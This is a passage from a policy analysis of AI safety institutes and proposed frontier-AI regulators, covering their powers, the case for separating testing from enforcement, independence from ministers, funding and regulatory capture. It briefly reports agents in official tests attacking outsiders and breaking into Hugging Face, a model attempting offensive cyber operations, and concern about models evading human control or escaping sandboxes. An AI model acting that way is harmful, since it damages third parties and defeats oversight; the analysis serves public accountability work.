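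The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. Developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation must identify, assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the ministry. The government set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect a company's premises. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

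On paper this is much more than the British or American institutes can do, but the penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. The European maximum is several hundred times higher, even for a small provider. The Korean government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines. Compliance with the ministry's orders would therefore depend mainly on how much a company wanted to stay on good terms with the government and how much it valued its Korean customers.

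### Japan, France, Canada, Singapore, India and Australia

The other institutes are closer to the British model. The budgets given here date from their launch or announcement and may have changed.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Much of its early work consisted of guides that help companies evaluate their own systems and test them with simulated attacks. In 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The government relies on voluntary cooperation, which may work better with Japanese firms that deal with ministries every day than with a developer in San Francisco.

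France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, announced in January 2025, brings together four existing bodies without creating a new organisation: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team of digital experts. A defence and national security office under the prime minister helps to steer it. France can rely on the AI Office to enforce the law on general-purpose models, so its institute has less need of legal powers.

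Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It sits within the federal industry department and pays for research at universities and the National Research Council. It has no enforcement powers. The bill that would have created Canada's first AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre already had S$50 million in public funding and works with the government's media and technology regulator. India announced its institute in January 2025, with a "hub and spoke" design in which a small central team shares the research among universities and other partners. In November 2025, Australia announced an institute that would open in early 2026 with A$29.9 million to advise the country's existing regulators. At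 about the same time, the Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws, having earlier considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI.

These institutes give their governments people who understand the technology, which may be the most urgent need for a country with no frontier developer. But the institutes have little bargaining power with companies. Even the British institute, which has far more money, temporarily lost access in September 2026, and a smaller institute would have less to offer a company in return for early access to a model.

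### China's two arrangements

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association to the world as its equivalent of an AI safety institute, and uses a different body to control AI at home. The association began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and policy groups, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It serves as a counterpart for foreign institutes but has no authority over Chinese companies.

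The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has authority over generative AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach of the rules or if the breach is serious. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

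China has required checks before release for longer than the EU has had powers over models, and it has carried out hundreds of them. This is evidence that a government can run such a system without stopping the industry, since Chinese companies now make some of the world's best open-weight models. But much of the assessment concerns political content, which is far easier to check than whether a model could help design a pathogen. The rules also leave out systems that companies use only internally. The regulator answers to the Communist Party leadership, so it offers little guidance on how a public body that answers to citizens and courts could hold developers to account.

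### The international network

The institutes also work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission, but not China. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American bodies had already done.

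Much of its practical work has consisted of joint testing exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They found that apparently small differences in method, and in how each team hosted the model, could affect the results. Later exercises tested models in several languages and looked at AI agents. This work is slow, but a regulator would need it, because a company facing an order will object if two competent laboratories can get different results from the same model.

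Choosing an open-weight model also meant that no institute had to ask for access, which is the hardest problem. The network is not based on a treaty and cannot require members to share models or findings. Britain and the United States were both members in September 2026, but membership gave Britain no right to object when its testers lost access.

### The bodies compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Not established" means that no reliable current figure could be found.

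| Body | Legal basis | Parent body | Staff or budget | Compulsory access? | Power to stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No Act of Parliament | Central government; its original department no longer exists | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | No | No |
| US centre | No statutory powers over developers | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year; staff not established | No | No, though the federal government has ordered a model's withdrawal |
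| EU AI Office | AI Act | European Commission | 36 in the evaluation unit; total not established | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, through the Commission |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Not established | Not for the institute; the ministry can demand documents and inspect | Not for the institute; the ministry can order a company to stop a breach |
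| Japan | No regulatory powers | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Not established | No | No |
| France | No regulatory powers | Joint arrangement under central government | Not established | No; the EU AI Office has this power | No; the Commission has this power |
| Canada | No regulatory powers | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | No | No |
| Singapore | No regulatory powers | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | No | No |
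| India | No regulatory powers | Government's IndiaAI programme | Not established | No | No |
| Australia | No regulatory powers | Federal industry department | A$29.9 million announced | No | No |
| China: safety association | No regulatory powers | Coalition of research bodies | Not established | No | No |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Rules of 2023 on generative AI services | Central government and Communist Party | Not established | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, it can suspend a service |

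## Whether one body should both test and enforce

Britain could create an accountability body by giving legal powers to its existing testing institute, which is already respected. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed this, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator separate from the institute. The choice depends largely on whether testers who rely on a company's trust could keep that trust once they had the power to punish the company.

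### The argument for two bodies

The argument for separating the tester from the enforcer has four steps:

1. Enforcement needs compulsion, because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.
2. Companies tell less to a body that can punish them.
3. Technical staff who depend on candid answers should therefore work somewhere that has no power to punish.
4. Their findings must still reach the enforcer, or the public gains little from the candour.

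American aviation has had a division like this for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves aircraft designs and punishes airlines that break the law. Congress first put the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, but passed an Act in 1974 that separated the board completely from the department. An investigator sometimes has to conclude that the regulator contributed to a crash, which is hard to do from inside the same department.

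### Compulsion without punishment

The UK institute lost access to new models in September 2026. It could rely only on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the goodwill of frontier labs, which supports the claim that an enforcer needs the power to compel labs.

But a body can have the power to compel evidence without the power to punish. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. A testing institute could have similar powers. The law would entitle it to a model and the developer's test results, a court would handle any refusal, and someone else would decide whether the model could be released. Peter Kyle's 2024 plan, which lapsed, would have partly achieved this by making the companies' testing agreements binding.

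Even if separate bodies should test and enforce, testing need not stay voluntary. Britain could give its institute a right to test models sold in Britain without turning it into a regulator.

### Whether companies tell an enforcer less

Aviation has some good evidence on this. In 1975 the FAA started a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, but many of them distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before passing anything on. The scheme has since gathered more than two million reports.

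Companies also hide information from regulators with enforcement powers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. The FAA could have demanded the information, but its staff did not know it was missing. A regulator with enough technical staff of its own would have had a better chance of noticing the gap, so the case is also a reason not to depend on companies' candour.

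The evidence from AI is thinner. Anthropic let METR examine internal data but withheld parts of METR's report from a parliamentary committee. It appears to have been more open with a tester than with an authority, but its stated reason was commercial sensitivity. Companies would have the same objection to a tester with no power to punish if it published its findings or stored them carelessly. Keeping secrets well may therefore do as much to make companies candid as giving up the power to fine.

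The UK institute has never had the power to punish anyone, yet it still lost access to new models for a time. Denying a testing body enforcement powers is therefore not enough to secure companies' cooperation.

The claim probably holds for information that companies volunteer, such as a worrying result that they don't yet understand. It is much weaker for information that a regulator knows how to request. Drug companies would rather keep some trial results private, but they give them to the US Food and Drug Administration because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

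### Whether testers need their own organisation

Aviation is good evidence for having an independent accident investigator, but it gives little reason to take testing away from the regulator. Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, the FAA reviews the manufacturer's tests and decides whether to approve the design. The NTSB does most of its work after something has gone wrong. The UK institute tests AI before release, so its work is closer to the FAA's, and the FAA both checks and enforces, as do the drug regulators.

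The July 2026 incident, in which agents in the institute's tests attacked outsiders, shows why the investigator matters. If the institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to judge whether its own staff had broken the rules it enforced on everyone else. An investigator that reported directly to Parliament could examine both the companies and the public testers.

Keeping testing and enforcement in one body has practical advantages. Few people can test a frontier model well, and they can earn more at AI companies, so two separate teams would compete for the same recruits. A regulator without its own testers would have to accept the institute's results or the developer's, and would struggle to defend a decision in court if it could not explain the tests itself. But some researchers might leave an institute that spent much of its time preparing legal cases.

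A single organisation could instead keep its testers and enforcers in separate teams, with rules on what they may share. This would be cheaper than two bodies, and the enforcers could get technical help quickly. But companies would have to trust an internal barrier they could not inspect, and the director of both teams could see what each one knew. A director who felt pressure to punish a company might break the testers' promises of confidentiality.

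### How findings reach the enforcer

When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will act and giving reasons if it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. UK ministers have no equivalent duty when the UK institute warns them about a model.

A duty to reply does not guarantee quick action. After a fuel-tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people, the NTSB recommended within months that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in aircraft fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its final rule until 2008. The engineering was difficult and expensive, which explains some of the delay. But a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A regulator warned about an unreleased model would need to answer in days and have some power to hold the release while it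 decided.

Even with two bodies, companies that are candid because the tester can't punish them will become less candid once they know it passes everything to a body that can. NASA deals with this by removing names from reports, which works when thousands of pilots send them in. It would not work for frontier AI, because a description of a new model's weaknesses would usually identify the developer.

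A better solution is to limit what the enforcer may do with the information. In the United States, for example, people suing for damages after a crash cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence. An AI law could let the regulator rely on volunteered findings to order a repair, but not to fine the company for the flaw it disclosed. A company that hid the flaw would get no protection. This would give companies a reason to disclose flaws early, though some of the conflict would remain, because a delay could cost a leading developer more than a fine.

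This evidence strongly supports a separate investigator and moderately supports a separate tester. The rules on how the enforcer may use information seem to matter more than whether testers and enforcers share an employer.

### Three British proposals

The ten gaps in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of November 2026 cover most of what an accountability body would do. Five concern information:

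- access to models
- independent verification of safety claims
- safety evidence before release
- incident reporting
- protection for whistleblowers

Three of the five issues concern control: limits on training and internal use, the power to halt a deployment, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The other two are the lack of agreed thresholds for acceptable risk and the lack of adequate redress for people harmed by AI.

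A testing institute with legal rights of access could fill some of the gaps in information but not the gaps in control, which are the main reason for adding a regulator. The committee says Britain must protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary work. Under its scheme, the institute supplies evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament set the limits, and a regulator applies them. The committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would help with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the detailed rules, though a regulator would still have to show what a careful developer should have done.

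The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's legal reach. A British regulator could control sales in Britain but would struggle to inspect training runs abroad. The committee calls for an international convention alongside its domestic proposals.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that wrongly flags workers for discipline. It found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but none coordinates the others. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that a single regulator should set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Woollacott reports that people would also have one place to take concerns about AI.

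According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and the regulator could pull systems off the market. An AI tool for planning a party would face light rules, while the committee would ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to evade human control. To apply that ban, someone would have to decide whether a particular model could evade human control, which is one of the hardest questions the AI Security Institute studies. A regulator concerned with human rights would therefore need either the institute's help or a similar laboratory of its own.

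A single regulator would make it harder for companies and officials to shift responsibility onto others, but it would have to cover a wide range of work. The staff who judge whether a hiring tool discriminates need different skills from those who test whether a model can break out of a sandbox, and a scandal in one field could occupy the regulator's leadership for months. Letting the regulator set policy as well as enforce it would also take some decisions about risk away from ministers, though the committee wants Parliament to write the broad principles into law.

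ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the institute into a licensing authority. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, with automatic approval if the application did not significantly increase the model's abilities. Data centres and cloud companies with capacity above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

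A data centre at that limit, running at full capacity, would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Covering them makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from splitting training across several smaller sites, but it would bring many more companies under the regulator.

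An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of models or applications. The plan would also prohibit some abilities and practices outright, including the use of AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces part of a letter that the institute's directors sent the prime minister in November 2026 and that he read to MPs. In it, they told him that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. The rule would therefore outlaw something the leading companies already do. ControlAI may well intend that, but it would put the new regulator in conflict from the start with every company whose cooperation the institute now depends on.

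ControlAI's proposal has the advantage of starting with people who know how to test models. But it has no separate investigator, and it calls the regulator independent while placing it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished.

### American proposals

Several American plans use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under government supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA examines them and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

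Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a body for frontier AI, and the White House has considered one. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on the idea, but that its success would depend on how they designed it.

FINRA both tests and enforces, so it is a counterexample to the claim that separate bodies must do the two jobs. An industry body like FINRA could also pay higher salaries than a government department and change technical rules faster than Congress. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend much on any single one. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. If one of them left or refused to pay, the whole body would be in trouble, and the remaining members would have obvious reasons to write rules that suited themselves. FINRA's power to expel a firm works because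 federal law keeps most non-members out of the business. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a decision could resign.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead separates setting standards from checking compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have six months to define and publish hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, working with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to check the safeguards, much as federal supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

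The framework puts a common scale first, because examiners can't enforce a standard that nobody has written. That seems right, but it is less clear that six months is enough. Nuclear hazard categories rest on well-understood physics, whereas two AI laboratories can get different results from the same model. Examiners inside a company would learn far more than occasional visitors, but they might also come to see its problems the way its managers do.

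In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill makes testing compulsory but sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer could in principle get a bad result and still deploy. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

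Other members of Congress would give the job to different organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would rely on licensed independent verifiers, private organisations that check developers' safety claims under public rules. This could expand testing faster than government hiring would allow, but a verifier that wants repeat business has a motive to be lenient, so someone must be willing to revoke its licence. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would create a cabinet-level agency. Its rank would help in disputes with the Pentagon or the Commerce Department but would also bring it close to the president.

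AI developers have disagreed about how much regulation they want. In 2025, Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and test results, with penalties for false statements. That year, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. Neither company was then asking for a regulator that could refuse a release. Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would still test their own models and decide whether to release them, but misleading the public about either would be illegal.

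None of the American bills described here is known to have become law by early December 2026. The table compares the more detailed proposals with current British policy. "Not established" means no reliable answer could be found.

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who decides what is safe enough? | Who can stop a release? | Who pays? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AI Security Institute | Government, accountable to Parliament | A regulator separate from the institute | Not established | Published in November 2026; no bill |
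| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Not established | Parliament sets principles; codes of practice add detail | A single AI regulator | Not established | Published in September 2026; no bill |
| ControlAI | AI Security Institute, as regulator | A new AI Security Board | The same board | Not specified | Campaign proposal |
| FINRA model | The industry body's examiners | The industry body, under a federal agency | The industry body, if membership is compulsory | Member companies | Under discussion in July 2026 |
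| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Examiners inside the companies | Federal agencies, through hazard levels | Not established | Not established | Policy proposal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Congress, on the department's advice | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | Not established | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Existing UK regulators | The institute, by agreement; regulators in their own fields | Each regulator in its own field | Nobody, for a frontier model as such | Existing budgets | Current policy |

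### The case for relying on existing regulators

Many people think Britain does not need a new body. When an MP asked Kyle in July 2025 whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers, his junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024, had also endorsed this approach.

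The case for leaving enforcement to existing regulators is that the harm an AI model can cause depends on how it is used. The same model can summarise a novel or suggest a dose of medicine, and only the second use needs a doctor's attention. A medical regulator already knows what a dangerous error looks like, has legal powers over the people who might make it, and can act without waiting for a new law. A general AI regulator would have to learn about every industry, and companies might receive contradictory orders from two authorities. Setting it up would also take time and draw skilled staff away from existing regulators.

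Britain has at least 13 regulators whose responsibilities touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom, all of which gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

These regulators told the committee in February 2026 that a lack of resources was their greatest obstacle and that new legal powers alone would not solve the problem. A new regulator could face the same obstacle if Parliament gave it strong powers but left it as short of staff as the existing ones. For harms such as discrimination in hiring, giving an existing regulator more money might achieve more, and sooner, than creating a new one.

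Some uses of AI have no specialist regulator, however, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out in evidence that Computer Weekly reported in 2024. Its legal analysis found that in these areas general laws on data protection and equality often failed to protect people or give them an effective remedy. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a speaker quoted the institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The gaps in coverage are a problem for the policy, though public attitudes don't settle which design works best.

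Point-of-use regulation also tends to reach the wrong company, because a hospital or employer that buys an AI tool can't inspect how the developer trained the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to these customers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the danger. Even if 13 regulators each find the same flaw through a different customer, none can order the developer to fix the model for everyone.

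A more basic difficulty with frontier models is that some harm happens before any customer uses them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal testing. No hospital, bank or employer had bought the model, so no sector regulator was responsible for it.

The government told Parliament on 7 September that existing security best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If so, Britain may need wider use of known precautions more than it needs a regulator. The government was considering stronger protections in its existing cyber security rules, with technical help from the institute.

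But best practice is mostly advice, and in these cases neither the developers nor the government's own institute had followed it. Narayan also said that the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards. Rules for potential victims were therefore not enough, and someone would also have to impose precautions on the people running the agents. An existing cyber regulator might do that if Parliament extended its powers to AI developers, but it would then be doing much of a frontier AI regulator's job.

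Governments without a specialist regulator may still intervene, and do so bluntly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. A permanent body with published rules could still make mistakes, but companies would know in advance what it could order and how to appeal.

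A mixed system resolves most of these objections. Sector regulators would keep overseeing how AI is used, and a small frontier body would oversee developers and their models. The two would need a clear rule for cases that fall between them, such as a flaw that appears only when a bank connects a model to its payment system. The EU already divides the work roughly this way.

The British government has not accepted the need for a new body. It made no commitments by its November deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that the institute would publish details of new international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A cabinet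 committee can make departments work together but has no authority over developers.

According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham also told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might be "embedded within the AI labs". When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with his principles, Burnham replied that some people in the industry had said intervention was needed. He did not say what would happen if a company turned the experts away.

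## Independence from ministers and from companies

Ministers and companies will both try to influence whoever regulates frontier AI. A minister may want a launch to go ahead because it brings investment, and a company will want its own model approved. A regulator is independent if it can decide against either of them without being punished for it.

A law can't achieve this just by calling a body independent. It has to provide several separate protections:

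- Ministers do not choose the body's leaders alone.
- Leaders serve fixed terms, and ministers can remove them early only for reasons listed in the law, such as misconduct.
- Nobody can cut the budget to punish a decision.
- The body can publish its findings without asking a minister or a company.
- Officials declare their interests, stay out of decisions that affect them, and wait before joining a company they have regulated.

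A body can have four of these protections and lose its independence for want of the fifth.

### Appointments and fixed terms

Marcus Bokkerink became chair of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2022, for a five-year term according to BusinessCloud. He resigned in January 2025, after ministers met regulators and asked them to focus on economic growth. The UK Government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presented the appointment of his replacement, Doug Gurr, as part of the same push for growth. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* that the government was widely believed to have forced Bokkerink out. If so, the fixed term gave him little protection, because ministers can press a chair to resign without formally dismissing them.

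Gurr had once run Amazon's British business but was by then the director of the Natural History Museum, so was not regulating a current employer. The process was also weak because scrutiny came late. A House of Commons committee questioned Gurr before the permanent appointment in February 2026 and approved it with reservations, but by then Gurr had been doing the job for 13 months. A law could prevent this by limiting interim appointments to a few months.

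The directors of the US testing centre have no fixed term. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary that the government had removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. He also cited reports that the White House had pushed out the next director, Chris Fall, who officially resigned. An AI regulator has to recruit some of its experts from AI companies. If a government can dismiss them over where they used to work, it can also decide which companies' critics and friends become regulators.

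### The president's power to dismiss

Until 2026, the United States usually made regulators independent by setting them up as commissions. Several commissioners shared the power, and the president could remove them only "for cause". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power.

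The ruling almost certainly covers an AI accountability body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies on the government's behalf as executive activities. A regulator that could halt a deployment would do at least one of these. The court didn't fully define executive power, and it accepted that some public offices may have none. An institute that only did research might therefore keep some protection from removal, but one that could compel companies to hand over models probably would not.

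So far the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the only exception. On the same day, the court upheld by five votes to four the rule that a president needs cause to remove one of its governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a governor must also receive notice and a chance to respond, and that courts can keep the governor in office while the case continues. The majority relied on the central bank's resemblance to two national banks of the early republic. No AI regulator has a similar historical precedent. Congress also could not get around this by placing an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve. As the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out, the court said that Congress may not give the central bank regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

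Congress can still require Senate approval of the body's leaders, a quorum, or a supermajority that needs votes from the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president to use the body against a disfavoured company. They would do much less if a president wanted a dangerous launch to go ahead, because the launch proceeds unless the body acts, and every extra voting rule makes it harder to act. They would also slow down an urgent halt order.

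The ruling may affect how much power Congress gives an American AI regulator. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenting justices suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if the agencies had not been protected from the president. Members of Congress who distrust the current or next president now have a reason to keep a new AI agency weak.

Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle. Parliament could write strong protections against removal into an AI law, although a later Parliament could repeal them. Bokkerink's departure suggests that these protections would also have to deal with informal pressure.

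### Who pays

Regulators get their money in different ways, and each gives somebody some leverage.

| Source of money | Example | Approximate yearly amount | Who gains leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2026 | Ministers |
| Compulsory levy on industry | UK Financial Conduct Authority | £755 million in 2024–25 | Regulated firms, to a limited extent |
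| Treasury and industry fees | US Food and Drug Administration | $6.7 billion in 2023, nearly half from fees | Congress and companies |
| Members' fees to a self-regulatory organisation | US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | More than $1 billion | Member firms, through seats on the board |

These bodies do very different amounts of work, so their total budgets aren't a guide to what an AI regulator should cost. For independence, the source of the money matters more than the amount. Treasury funding means the regulator doesn't depend on companies for money, but ministers can cut its budget over a decision they dislike without having to give that as the reason.

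Firms have to pay a levy whether or not they like the regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority sets its own fees after consulting the firms, and most of the money it collects in fines goes to the Treasury, so it has little financial reason to impose them. The US Food and Drug Administration is more exposed to industry pressure. Congress renews its main drug fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated with the industry over targets such as how quickly it reviews applications, which gives companies a regular opportunity to ask for faster reviews.

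Frontier AI developers could afford a levy. Raising the UK institute's £66 million equally from five developers would cost each about £13 million a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system. But relying on so few companies would be as much a problem for a levy as for a FINRA-style body, because the regulator would lose a fifth of its income if one developer left. An AI levy would need a Treasury guarantee to cover any shortfall, and a budget set for several years at a time.

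Fees to a self-regulatory organisation resemble a levy, but the people who pay them also help run the organisation. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but critics worry that the public members can acquire interests of their own and gradually lose sight of the public's. The article proposes keeping all industry money away from the writing of safety standards and spending it on shared testing tools instead. That is sensible because whoever defines "safe" can decide the result of a test in advance.

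### Permission to publish

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the US testing centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, then wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) asked them to let the research appear "to the extent possible". According to the letter, an executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

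The centre still published some findings. In July it and the UK institute jointly released an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, finding that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. If a body can publish only the results that the government finds convenient, its reports may all be accurate and still give the public a distorted picture.

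Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers can learn from detailed findings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for officials, with the boundaries fixed from the start. A law could also require the body to publish at least the rating by a deadline. This would prevent ministers from concealing a poor result while still letting them keep technical details secret.

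### How companies capture a regulator

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this and lists conditions that make capture more likely, all of which apply to frontier AI: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than officials, and money concentrated in a few hands.

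Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that capture often comes from ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in complicated technical fields. Officials who work with a company's engineers every week may start to see its problems as the engineers do.

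Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules with the wrong priorities. These numbers show which channels experts notice but don't measure how often companies changed a decision.

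Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the most common arguments used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape and that the national interest requires restraint. Knowing this helps in spotting a pattern, but such arguments can also be true. A regulator needs its own people, computers and information to check whether a particular rule would slow useful work.

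The UK institute depends on industry to some degree for staff, computing power and information. Its recruits from AI companies bring expertise, but also friendships with people whose models they now test. It can use public computers, but the credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be worth about three times the institute's annual funding. The dependence on information is probably the most harmful, because a regulator can hire elsewhere or rent other computers, but only the developer has the unreleased model.

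*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends addressing these causes with a waiting period before officials can join AI laboratories, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with varied members, and enough machine-learning experts on staff to check companies' claims. A legal right to see models would remove the need to stay on good terms with a company to keep testing its products.

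*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* doubts the common fear that large companies will use a regulator to keep out smaller rivals, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It expresses more concern about the many other interests that could try to sway a central regulator. For example, a profession that fears competition from AI might press for restrictions that have little to do with safety. Rules on lobbying should therefore cover everyone who meets the regulator, including campaign groups and unions.

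### The ARIA dispute

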